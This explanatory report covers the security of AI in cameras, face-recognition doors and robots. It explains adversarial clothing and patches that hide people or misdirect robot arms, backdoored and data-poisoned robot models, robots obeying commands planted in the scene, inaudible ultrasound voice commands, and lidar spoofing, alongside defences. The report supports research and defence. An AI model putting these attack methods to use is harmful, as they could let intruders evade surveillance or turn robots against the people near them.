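# Physical AI security: the cyber and physical risks of AI in cameras, sensors and robots

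## How AI is built into a camera, a door or a robot

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that runs in, or directs, a device that senses the world and may act on it. The term covers surveillance cameras that detect people, doors that open to known faces, warehouse robots, drones and self-driving cars. Such a device is a computer on a network, so intruders can break into it much as they break into a laptop. It also relies on a trained model to interpret its sensor data, so someone can mislead it without touching its software, for instance by holding a printed pattern in front of the lens. The harm depends largely on what the device can move. If a security camera misses a burglar, its owner may lose some stock, but a robot arm that swings at the wrong moment can break someone's wrist.

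### A phrase with several meanings

Aslan Miriyev and Mirko Kovač, roboticists at Imperial College London and the Swiss research institute Empa, defined "physical AI" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2020. Brogan's *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*, the college's announcement of the paper, says this was the first definition. Empa's *Physical AI (PAI)* describes the theory and practice of building physical systems that can do what intelligent organisms typically do. Miriyev and Kovač were thinking of robots rather than smart cameras, and wanted students to learn materials science, biology and chemistry alongside computing so that they could develop robot bodies and brains together.

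What most people now mean by "physical AI" comes more from the chip industry. In May 2023 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a semiconductor conference that the next wave of AI would be "embodied AI". NVIDIA (2023) reported that his examples even included chatbots that understand the physical world. By June 2024 Huang was calling the next wave "physical AI". According to Quartz, NVIDIA then defined this as models that understand instructions and carry out complex tasks in the real world on their own. The later wording in NVIDIA's *What Is Physical AI?* is about machines such as factory robots and robotaxis, and fixed cameras appear further down, among the industrial uses.

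CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the field is so new that it lacks a shared name, with some companies preferring "embodied AI" and others "physical AI" or "generative physical AI". Many papers use "embodied AI" and "physical AI" interchangeably, and *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) does so explicitly. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that learn from, reason about and act in the physical world, a description that would fit physical AI equally well. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world*, an article that gives its author's own views, distinguishes the two terms. In that article, embodied AI centres on the intelligence that comes from a hardware body interacting with its environment, while physical AI is the broader framework in which software controls many kinds of body.

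*Physical AI*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), instead distinguishes embodied AI, which researchers can study entirely in a simulator, from physical AI, which has to intervene in a real physical process. Physical AI does not need a single body to do this, so a system that measures traffic across a city and retimes the signals could qualify. The paper also requires that the system have a way to intervene, either through its own motors or through commands to other equipment, and that the result feed back into its next decision.

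An alarm camera is hard to classify under that test. A camera that only recognises people fails, since the Shanghai team classes a perception model on its own as a component. A camera that sets off a loudspeaker comes closer to passing, while one that texts a guard acts only through the guard. For security purposes the strict test probably leaves out too much, because a burglar who can hide from the detector gets past the building's protection whatever the camera is set up to do after a detection. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also use a broad definition in *Safety in Embodied AI*, and count the face-recognition door as the simplest embodied system.

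### The loop in three devices

All of these devices run a sense-decide-act loop, in which the device measures its surroundings, a model interprets them, and the device responds. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with the same short title, describes this loop for robots. Sensors measure the robot's body and its environment, a model selects an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and new measurements show what happened. The robot needs this last step because a gripper can close without picking up the cup, and a robot that cannot check will carry on as if it had succeeded.

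In a warehouse camera that raises alarms, for example, the model is an object detector, a neural network that marks and labels each thing it recognises in an image. Axis, a camera maker, sells one that detects, classifies and counts people and vehicles. The customer then adds rules, such as a line nobody may cross or an area where nobody may stay longer than a set time. When a rule is triggered, the camera or other software can record video, play an audio message or alert security staff. The "decide" step therefore has two parts, a learned one that labels a shape as a person and an ordinary rule that turns the label into an alarm, and an attacker can target either. For some of its cameras, Axis lists as a consideration that humans and vehicles should look like humans and vehicles, but an intruder may deliberately avoid looking like a person.

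Makers divide the camera's work differently between the device and the cloud (computers in a data centre that the device reaches over the internet). The detector from Axis analyses live video on the camera, with no server. Qualcomm describes a platform in which recording and machine learning happen on the camera or on a box nearby, and only thumbnails and metadata (descriptions of the video) go to the cloud. Verkada processes and stores data in both places and lets customers search footage by face. Someone who copies the cloud's files therefore gets thumbnails and metadata from Qualcomm's design, but stored footage from Verkada's.

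The door runs a face matcher. This is a neural network, call it f, that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, trained so that two pictures of one person give lists that lie close together. When an employee enrols, the system stores that person's list as a template, t. When somebody stands at the door, the matcher computes f(x) from the new picture x, measures the distance d to each template, and releases the lock if the smallest distance is within a threshold τ:

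min d(f(x), tᵢ) ≤ τ

Raising τ admits more strangers, and lowering it shuts out more employees. The matcher can run inside the door unit, so the door still works when the internet connection fails. An administrator adds and removes people through a server or a cloud account. An outsider can therefore get in either by looking enough like an enrolled person to the matcher or by getting enrolled.

The third device is a mobile robot with an arm, which an employee might ask to bring a blue box to the packing table. In one design, a language model acts as a planner, breaking the request into steps and choosing each from a list of skills the robot already has, such as driving to a shelf or grasping a box. Other software then carries out the steps. The alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot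 movements. RT-2, an early example that the Shanghai team cites, was trained on images, text and robot demonstrations. Another program or a person can read a planner's list of steps before the robot moves, but a VLA doesn't have to produce such a list.

Timing limits what the robot can leave to the cloud. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can plan tasks slowly and still correct itself quickly when it touches something. It can wait for a data centre to choose its next skill, but the controller that stops the arm pressing too hard belongs on the robot because a late correction is useless. A VLA falls between these cases, and designers may put it on the robot or on a nearby computer.

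Surveys divide these systems in different ways. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses perception, decision and control, while *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four layers that include parts an engineer might forget. The lowest layer holds the sensors and motors. The second holds the operating system and the middleware (software that passes messages between a robot's programs), and the third holds the models and planners. The top layer is the cloud, with its updates, training data and records from the whole fleet.

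### What an attacker can reach

The easiest form of access to get is being in the scene the device observes. Anyone who can walk past the camera, stick a sign on a wall or talk within earshot of the robot has it. The owner cannot easily remove this access, because a device that watches a shared space has to accept input from strangers. An attacker within radio range is close enough to exchange wireless signals with the device or interfere with them. Attacks with light or sound require similar closeness, and often a clear line to the sensor.

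An attacker with local network access is on the same wired or Wi-Fi network as the device, perhaps through an infected office computer. An attacker with a cloud account can work from anywhere and reach every device the account manages. Verkada advertises a system built for thousands of sites, and the scale that makes it convenient for customers would also help anyone who stole an administrator's password. People who make or deliver the device, its software, its model or its training data have supply-chain access, so they can tamper with what they supply before it reaches the buyer.

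The attacks enter the loop at different points:

| Attack | Where it enters the loop | Access it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial object: a real object or printed pattern, optimised so that a model misreads the scene | Between sensing and deciding | A place in the scene |
| Signal injection: light, sound or radio energy makes a sensor report something that is not there | Sensing | Radio range, or a clear line to the sensor |
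| Presentation attack: a photograph or mask takes the place of a living person | Sensing, at the door | A place in the scene |
| Command injection through the scene: a model obeys text or speech that has no authority to give orders | Deciding, in the planner or VLA | A place in the scene |
| Dangerous order: a user asks for something harmful and the model does not refuse | Deciding | Permission to instruct the robot |
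| Backdoor: a hidden behaviour lies dormant in the model until a chosen trigger appears | Deciding, though the planting comes much earlier | The supply chain |
| Takeover: an attacker gains control through a flaw in the software, network link or cloud account | Any point, including the motors | Radio range, the local network or a cloud account |
| Theft of recordings: someone copies what the device has stored or sent | After sensing | The local network or a cloud account |

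Damage often occurs far from the point of entry. Feng and colleagues trace three attack chains as illustrations, not as a full classification. In the first, a laser pulse fired into a sensor makes the machine detect an obstacle that isn't there and brake hard. In the second, an unauthenticated program joins the robot's internal message system and sends a false speed, which drives a motor past its safe range. In the third, an attacker poisons a demonstration in the training data, and a particular scene later triggers the planted behaviour. The second attack bypasses the AI altogether, so a better model would not have prevented it.

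Attackers can also target the face-recognition door through its network connection or by editing its list of employees, neither of which involves perception. This counts against the principle in Li and colleagues that each added capability opens new ways to attack, so that adversaries of the door can target only what it perceives. The principle seems right about the model alone.

### Security, safety and robustness

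Security is about protecting against an opponent, safety is about preventing injury, and robustness is about handling unusual inputs. Traditionally, according to Feng and colleagues, security covers deliberate attacks and safety covers random faults and hazards, though Chinese uses one word for both. Gao and colleagues describe robustness as maintaining performance under disturbances and changes.

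If dust settles on a warehouse camera's lens and the detector misses a person in the blurred image, that is a failure of robustness. Nobody intended it, and the maker can train the detector on blurred images or add a check for dirty lenses. If a burglar smears grease on the lens, the image might be identical and the same remedies would help, but it is now a security problem because the burglar chooses when it happens. The owner can therefore learn very little about how often a burglar will succeed from how often dust causes a miss. If an intruder on the network replaces the live video with footage of last night's empty aisle, the lens is clean and the detector correctly finds nobody in the frames it receives, so making the detector more robust would not help.

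Whether any of the three is also a safety problem depends on what the camera's output is used for. If it slows the robot when somebody steps into the aisle, all three can lead to the robot running a person over. If it only summons a guard, the direct loss is probably stock. Good security does not make a machine safe, because a robot that no one has attacked can still drop a box on somebody's foot.

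### Firmware, root access and CVE numbers

Firmware is software that a manufacturer stores in a device's permanent memory to start and run the hardware. On a modern camera, it may include the AI. Axis has included its detector in the firmware since version 10.2 or 10.3, depending on the camera's AI processor, so a person who can replace the firmware can replace the detector. Verkada sends new firmware over the internet. Quick updates fix known vulnerabilities sooner, but they also give an attacker inside the manufacturer a way to reach every customer. A digital signature on each update lets the device reject software from outsiders, but it does not help if the attacker controls the signing.

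Root access means control of "root", the administrator account on Linux and similar operating systems, which many of these devices run. Someone with root access can read nearly any file, change nearly any program and erase the logs. An intruder with root access to the warehouse camera could copy the live video, feed the detector old frames or switch off the alarm rule, and could then use the camera to attack other computers in the building. Intruders often start with a more limited account and exploit another flaw to gain root access.

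A CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. It consists of "CVE", a year and a serial number, and it lets the maker, the customer and the researcher who found the flaw confirm that they are discussing the same one. A separate score from 0 to 10 rates the flaw's severity. A long list of CVEs against a product can mean that its maker was careless, or that many people have looked hard at it. The catalogue also covers some attacks in the table much better than others. A faulty login page on a camera will normally get a number, but a shirt pattern that hides its wearer from the detector usually will not, because the maker has no particular line of code to fix.

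## Objects and patterns made to fool a vision model

An adversarial object is one made to fool a vision model, such as a shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The attacker optimises the pattern by running a computer search for colours that push a model towards a wrong output, without needing to understand why they work. Ordinary camouflage is designed to fool human eyes and does little against a detector. *AdvTiles* (2026) compared clothing from all round the wearer and found that ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, while the optimised clothing had an attack success rate above 90% from most angles.

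An attacker can also change the pixels of an image after the camera has captured it, but that takes access to the camera's data. The survey by Li and colleagues includes one such method, HitM, which intercepts the image before the operating system processes it. An adversarial object only has to be in the scene, but its maker loses control over the pixels because printing shifts the colours, cloth folds and the light changes. A laser or an ultrasonic tone puts a false signal into a sensor, whereas the camera records an adversarial shirt accurately and the error arises in the model.

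In 2018, an attack called RP2 used stickers to make models misread road signs. In 2019, Thys and colleagues designed a patch, 40 by 40 centimetres when printed, that a person had to hold in front of the torso. According to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), the patch cut a detector's average precision on people (a score that falls when the detector misses people or makes false detections) from 100% to 25.5%. Li and colleagues list that work as a digital attack on a set of photographs, so the 25.5% figure probably comes from patches pasted into the images.

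### A pattern that survives angle, distance and light

A pattern tuned to one photograph tends to fail in the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformations (EOT), in which the attacker tunes the pattern on many randomly altered views at once:

d* = arg max_d E_{t∼T} [ L( f( x ⊕ t(d) ), y ) ]

In this formula, d is the patch, defined by the colours of all its pixels, and t is one random change to it, such as a rotation, a smaller size or dimmer light. (Both letters had other meanings in the door's formula.) T is the range of changes the attacker expects, and t∼T means drawing t at random from that range. The expression x ⊕ t(d) is the picture x with the changed patch pasted in, f is the model, and y is the correct output, such as "person here". The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. E is the average over all the draws, and "arg max" means the patch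 with the highest average, which is d*.

The computer starts with a patch of arbitrary colours, pastes it into a batch of altered views and measures the loss. It then works out which small colour change to each pixel of the patch would raise the average loss, makes those changes and repeats the process. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 rounds for one object, which took about five hours on a single graphics card.

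Suppose pattern A produces a loss of 9 from the front but only 1 from the side and 1 in dim light, while pattern B produces 5 in all three conditions. A search using only the front view would choose A. EOT would choose B, because B's average loss is 5 and A's is 3.7.

A pattern with a high average success rate may still fail completely from one angle, and one failure may be enough to get a burglar detected if he has to walk the length of an aisle.

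### Hiding a person from the warehouse camera

To attack a detector like the one in the warehouse, the attacker pastes the patch onto every person in a set of pictures and searches for colours that minimise the detector's "person" scores, which is one way of maximising the loss. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) explains that designers turn the patch into clothing by repeating it across the cloth and adding random bending of the fabric to the transformations. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) optimised over whole walking videos instead of single pictures. Their printed garments suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings.

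Other recent garments have also worked well against detectors. In tests for *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches in front of a camera, with 20 runs for each combination of distance and angle. The success rate stayed high up to 30 degrees to either side. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until small heating units activate its heat-sensitive dye. A pattern appears within 50 seconds, and the shirt then hides its wearer from visible-light and infrared detectors with a success rate above 80%.

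These tests use real garments and real cameras, but the researchers normally choose the detector. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), for instance, used phone footage of a pedestrian, filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h, and ran it through the same detectors as in its digital experiments. Published trials on off-the-shelf security cameras are hard to find.

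*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that evading detection in one frame may achieve little if the system follows people over time and detects the same person a moment later. Many night-time systems also use thermal cameras, so an attack's success in visible light alone is weak evidence that it would work against them.

The longer a burglar is in view, the more likely the detector is to spot them at least once. If a shirt defeats the detector in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the burglar has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of getting through ten frames unseen. Consecutive frames look alike, so misses come in runs and the real chance could be much higher or lower. Whether an alarm goes off also depends on the customer's rule. An alarm on a line that nobody may cross could go off after a single detection, but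 a loitering alarm has to track the same person for a set time, so even a disguise that works only some of the time might defeat it.

### Pushing a robot arm off course

When a robot arm makes a wrong movement, it changes what the camera records next, so an early error can grow, but the robot also gets chances to recover. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three VLAs in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. When the camera image included a patch made with a method called TMA, OpenVLA failed every task. The failure rate was 54.65% for SpatialVLA and 24.75% for π0-fast. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how the models encode movements, since OpenVLA sorts each movement into one of 256 fixed bins and appears easier to push into a wrong one.

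They then printed the patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm running π0-fast, which failed 42.5% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts every failed task as a success for the attack, including tasks the robot would have failed anyway. In another experiment, a version of π0-fast that the same team trained with a backdoor completed only 60% of its tasks when nothing triggered the backdoor. If the ordinary model was about as unreliable on the real arm, the patch may have caused very few additional failures. Ordinary failures could also explain why the printed patch, oddly, did better than the simulated average.

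*Beyond the Patch* handles this problem better, at least in simulation, because its runs began only from positions in which the robot could succeed without an attack. The attacked model was a small neural network, much simpler than a VLA, that steers a gripper with a camera on its wrist towards a can of soup. Lee and colleagues optimised the surface of a mustard bottle so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead. They made a flat patch in the same way for comparison, and ran 500 trials per setting. The table gives the share of runs in which the gripper went to the attacker's object. Its last column is calculated from simple geometry for the middle of each range.

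| Camera's angle away from head-on | Flat patch | 3D object | Apparent area of a flat patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | almost 100% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% | 82% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 42% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 17% |

A flat patch viewed at an angle φ from head-on fills only cos φ of its head-on area, and its pattern looks squashed. A camera on a robot's moving wrist sees the patch from many steep angles during one task, so flat patches work less well against it than against a fixed camera. A bottle, by contrast, always has some side facing the camera.

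The moving camera also makes the attack harder because the object can leave the picture. When Lee and colleagues optimised the bottle only to cause wrong movements, the robot failed in 15.2% of runs, since it recovered once the bottle was out of view. When they optimised the bottle to attract the gripper, it stayed in view and the robot failed in 81.8% of runs.

The team also tested a cube and a cylinder on a real Fetch robot, with 30 runs for each object in each of two scenes. The robot missed its target in 73% and 77% of runs in the first scene and in 60% and 63% in the second, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. Changing the light during the run lowered the miss rate to 50%.

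*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to full VLAs and included controls. OpenVLA failed 24.1% of simulated tasks with normal objects, 31.1% when the object had random noise on its surface, and 88.1% with an optimised texture. For the newer π0.5, the figures were 2.8%, 7.4% and 69.3%. Most of the increase in failures therefore came from optimising the texture rather than from the object simply looking strange. With 3D-printed objects on a real Franka arm, the failure rate was about 67%. Flat patches reached 50% to 57% on the same arm, even when optimised with EOT.

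A flat patch can still disrupt a robot, especially when it lies under the object the robot has to pick up. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a 25-centimetre square patch in simulation, designed for a fixed camera and a wrist camera together. Across five models, the robot completed 26% to 50% of tasks when one version of the patch lay under the object, and 50% to 91% when it lay elsewhere on the table. In tasks with two objects, the robot completed only 2% to 3% when the patch was under the second object, and in most of the failed runs it had handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the patch.

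Robots can also fail badly when there is no attacker. In *WARP-VLA* (2026), moving only the wrist camera reduced π0.5's average success rate to 39.2%. If a robot misbehaves near a suspicious sticker, investigators should probably check the camera mount too.

### When the attacker does not have the model

The search for colours works best with access to the model's internals, known as white-box access, because the attacker can then calculate how each colour change would affect the loss. OpenVLA and π0 are openly available, but the maker of a commercial camera may never publish its detector. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also considers an attacker who can only submit pictures and instructions to a robot's model and read the actions it returns. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) instead limited the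 attacker to observing the opening of a robot's run. From that, they made a fixed patch that lowered task success for the rest of the run, in simulation and on real robots.

If the attacker cannot query the target either, they can optimise a pattern on another model and hope that it also fools the target. This is called transfer, and it probably works because models with similar training data or shared components rely on similar features of a picture. Chen and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Textures they made using OpenVLA caused the closely related OpenVLA-OFT to fail 62% to 71% of simulated tasks, while π0.5, which has a different design, failed 28% to 37%.

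Liu and colleagues developed a patch that transferred better between models. They optimised it on FastWAM, a "world action model" (related to the VLA, but also able to predict how the scene will develop), and tested it on four other models in simulation. The patch cut their task success from 93–99% to 26–50%. A square of random colours left success at 76–92%, so most of the drop came from the patch's optimised pattern. On FastWAM itself, however, even the random square cut success from 95.5% to 62.3%. Without that control, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the attack. Liu and colleagues also report that printed copies of the patch disrupted a real robot.

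A patch's effect depends heavily on the method used to make it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presented a patch meant to transfer between vision-language-action models (VLAs), including in real-world tests. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt that method on FastWAM, the same four models still completed 49% to 81% of their tasks.

### What happened on cars that people can buy

Ma and colleagues write that manipulations of the environment can remain effective across models, tasks and even software updates. The best test of this claim on cars is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024). On the roof of a parking structure, they tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They used three published attacks, which put patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars'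 cameras. Each attack had two versions, optimised on different laboratory detectors. One car could recognise both kinds of sign and the others one each, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between models. Laboratory transfer rates were evidently a poor guide to which product would fail, since one of the two successful attacks was RP2, with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

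Part of the explanation may be that the cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as though the sign were there. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the camera could recognise it, so a high average from EOT is not enough. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

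Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the one car without it withstood every attack and the car that failed twice had it. The trials took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and used attacks published between 2018 and 2022, so they don't show how these cars would respond to newer patterns.

A car's memory of the signs it has detected helps an attacker who wants it to recognise a sign that isn't there, because the attack only has to succeed for a moment. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that look like logos or graffiti but are detected as traffic signs. The patterns worked on two commercial systems in production cars.

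An attack that often fools a vision model may not affect the larger system that uses it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also included tracking, planning and control.

Ma and colleagues are right that such attacks can carry over, but the car trials make that a bad default assumption. If a warehouse camera system keeps some memory of earlier detections, hiding from it should likewise be harder than triggering a false detection. A burglar would have to stay undetected the whole time, while a prankster would need only one false detection to send guards to the scene.

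### Masking parts of the picture and comparing the answers

Many defences fail once somebody designs an attack specifically against them. *CertMask* (2025) contrasts these with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. PatchCleanser introduced the double-masking method and protects classifiers, which are models that give one label to a whole picture. It works because a patch cannot influence the model if a mask covers the whole patch.

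The owner first chooses the largest patch to guard against, then prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers a patch of that size anywhere in the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that larger patches need larger masks, and that more masks need more computation.

For example, a picture of a person is 12 columns wide, and the patch can be at most 2 columns wide. Four full-height masks are enough to ensure that one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is: A hides columns 1–4, B hides 4–7, C hides 7–10 and D hides 9–12. A burglar's patch covers columns 5 and 6.

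1. The defence runs the classifier once under each mask. With A, C or D in place the patch is still visible, and the label is "empty". B covers the patch, and the label is "person". Had all four labels agreed, the defence would have accepted that label and stopped.
2. Since B disagrees with the majority, the defence leaves B on the picture and adds each mask in turn. The patch stays covered throughout and the label is always "person". A label that survives this second round overrides the majority, so the final output is "person".
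3. A different patch in the same place might change the label only under A, giving "empty" there and "person" under the other three. The defence then leaves A on and adds each mask. With B added the patch disappears and the label changes to "person", so A's label fails the second round and the majority stands.

This is guaranteed to work only if the picture has passed a test without a patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes a test that tries every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, and certifies the picture only if the classifier gives the correct label each time. If any patch within the size limit is then added, at least one mask covers it, and what remains visible is the same as in the clean picture. The test has already shown that this view gets the correct label under any second mask, so the correct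 label always survives the second round if it is in the minority. A wrong label in the minority never survives, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

With k masks, the test runs the classifier k(k + 1)/2 times, which is 10 times for four masks and 666 for 36. In this small example, masks A and C together hide 8 of the 12 columns, so the classifier has to recognise a person from a third of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and could certify 62.1%, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), so about 22 pictures in 100 got the right label without a guarantee.

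Newer versions reduce these drawbacks. *CertMask* reports better accuracy on both measures and certification computation that grows only linearly. Mask-aware training masks parts of the training images so that the classifier learns to handle gaps, and leaves the procedure and its guarantee unchanged.

The assumption about size is harder to avoid. PatchCleanser's 62.1% applies to one square patch that covers 2% of the picture. A sticker on a road sign might be that small, but a burglar's patterned shirt and trousers can easily cover more, and a mask large enough to cover the outfit would also hide the burglar from the model. *CertMask* leaves patches of unknown size to future work. Large patterns are a problem for other defences too, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports that one outfit defeated several.

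The tester certifies pictures known to be clean, but a camera at work has no clean copy of its footage to test. The 62.1% is how often the guarantee held on a test collection, so a guard cannot use it to tell whether the guarantee holds for the picture on the screen. *PatchDEMUX* extends the method to pictures with several labels, but a VLA outputs movements rather than labels. Two slightly different movements may both be fine, so it is less obvious what agreement would mean for a robot.

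### Training a VLA on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to a model's training data, together with the output the model should have given. It could in principle teach a robot to reach for the soup can whatever stands beside it, but it offers no guarantee, and how well it works for VLAs is still unclear. Chen and colleagues call for this general kind of training, but the defences they compared were simple filters on the incoming picture: JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and fewer colour levels. Their textures still caused a failure rate of about 87% with any of these filters in place.

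Their controls suggest that more variety in the training pictures would not be enough, because the VLAs coped fairly well with random noise and unusual colours but still failed on optimised textures. Training would probably have to include optimised patterns, which are slow to make. In *Beyond the Patch*, one texture took five hours to optimise against a small network, and a training set might need thousands, optimised against a much larger one. Developers would be tempted to train on weaker attacks that are quicker to produce, but a robot that resists those could still fail against a texture optimised for longer.

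## False signals sent into the sensor

Signal injection uses light, sound or radio energy to falsify a sensor's measurement without changing the scene. A convincing false measurement would mislead even a perfect model that no printed pattern could fool, because the model depends on its sensors.

Better training can in principle protect a model against adversarial objects, but it cannot restore information that the sensor never delivered. Encryption does not help either. As *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains, the false signal uses the same physical channel as the real one and the attacker never touches the digital data, so the device would encrypt a false reading. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Phantom Menace* that the attacker can also switch off the signal, whereas a sticker stays on the wall.

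Some attacks are hard to classify. Projecting a false image onto a wall changes the scene itself, and the camera records the light correctly, but Lu and colleagues count this as a sensor attack.

### Ultrasound that a microphone records as speech

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz, too high for people to hear. A microphone should not turn it into audible speech, but microphones are slightly non-linear, meaning that their output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled this with a squared term:

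output = A·s + B·s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants. The attacker uses recorded speech, m, to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency F, so that s = (1 + m) cos(2πFt). Squaring this gives:

s² = ½ + m + ½m² + ½(1 + m)² cos(4πFt)

The last term lies at about twice the ultrasonic frequency, and a filter behind the microphone removes it along with the A·s term. The m term is the original speech, now at its normal audible frequencies, so it passes through the filter. The m² term adds some distortion. In one test, the researchers put a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz wave. The air carried sound at 18, 20 and 22 kHz, but the microphone's output also contained 2 kHz.

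Researchers tried the attack on 16 device models and succeeded on nearly all of them. The maximum distance ranged from 2 cm to 175 cm, depending mostly on the device's audio hardware. An Amazon Echo recognised an order to open the back door from 165 cm away. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success at somewhat longer distances, in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Echo at 2 metres.

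Inaudible commands would probably be harder to use in a warehouse because of the noise. When Zhang, Yan and colleagues played background noise to an Apple Watch, its recognition of one inaudible command fell from 100% at office noise levels to 30% at street levels. The devices tested are also about a decade old, and the microphones in current robots may respond differently.

### Lidar echoes that arrive at the wrong time

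A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. The light travels out and back, so the distance d is half the delay Δt multiplied by the speed of light c:

d = c·Δt / 2

A lidar calculates an object's distance by multiplying the time a laser pulse takes to return by the speed of light, then halving the result because the pulse travels out and back. An echo that arrives after 67 nanoseconds puts the object about 10 metres away (300,000,000 m/s × 0.000000067 s / 2). The lidar repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of dots. If an attacker's laser pulse reaches the receiver 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records an object about 10 metres away in that direction. Each extra nanosecond of delay moves the false point 15 cm farther away.

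An attacker who stands 20 metres away and responds to each lidar pulse when it arrives can create false points only at 20 metres or beyond, because the response reaches the sensor no sooner than a real echo from that distance would. To place a point closer, the attacker must predict the pulse and fire before it arrives. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes earlier work that did this, putting false points very close to the victim's vehicle. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites an attack that could corrupt 99% of the points within an 83-degree field of view.

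Newer lidars vary the time between pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, which makes the pulses hard to predict. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), this hinders attackers who want to create a particular false object, but not those who only want to remove real ones. To remove objects, an attacker fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, without synchronising with it. This saturates the receiver and turns the point cloud into near-random noise, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), which also cites evidence that existing countermeasures would not reliably keep pedestrians detectable.

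Robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each point cloud to the previous ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected a false wall that moved back and forth, so that the matching software registered the wall's movement as the robot's own. In simulation, this caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall.

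They then attacked a real lidar indoors, on a rig resembling a mobile robot, and reached nearly 100% with three positioning programs. That figure comes from running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 separate laser attacks. The attack requires a lidar with a known scan pattern, and Nagata and colleagues expect it to work less well on newer models.

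An attacker can disrupt a lidar's electronics with radio interference, without having to imitate its laser light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports tests on five lidars in which the interference added false points, removed real ones or switched the unit off. Some of these effects came from disturbing internal monitors, such as the temperature sensor, to trigger the lidar's fault handling.

### Eight attacks on a robot's cameras and microphone

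Lu and colleagues investigated what such signals do to VLAs. Six of their eight attacks target cameras:

- **Laser blinding:** a strong laser overexposes the picture.
- **Light projection:** a projector puts a false image into the scene or onto the lens.
- **Laser colour strips:** many cameras read a picture row by row, so a flickering laser colours some rows and not others.
- **Electromagnetic colour strips:** interference destroys rows on their way from the image chip to the processor, and the camera then decodes later rows in the wrong colours.
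- **Electromagnetic truncation:** interference corrupts the markers for where a picture starts and ends, so the camera joins parts of different pictures.
- **Ultrasound blur:** sound shakes the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, which then corrects for movement that did not happen.

The other two attacks target the microphone. Voice denial of service masks the user's instruction with inaudible noise, and voice spoofing adds words using ultrasound or a modulated laser.

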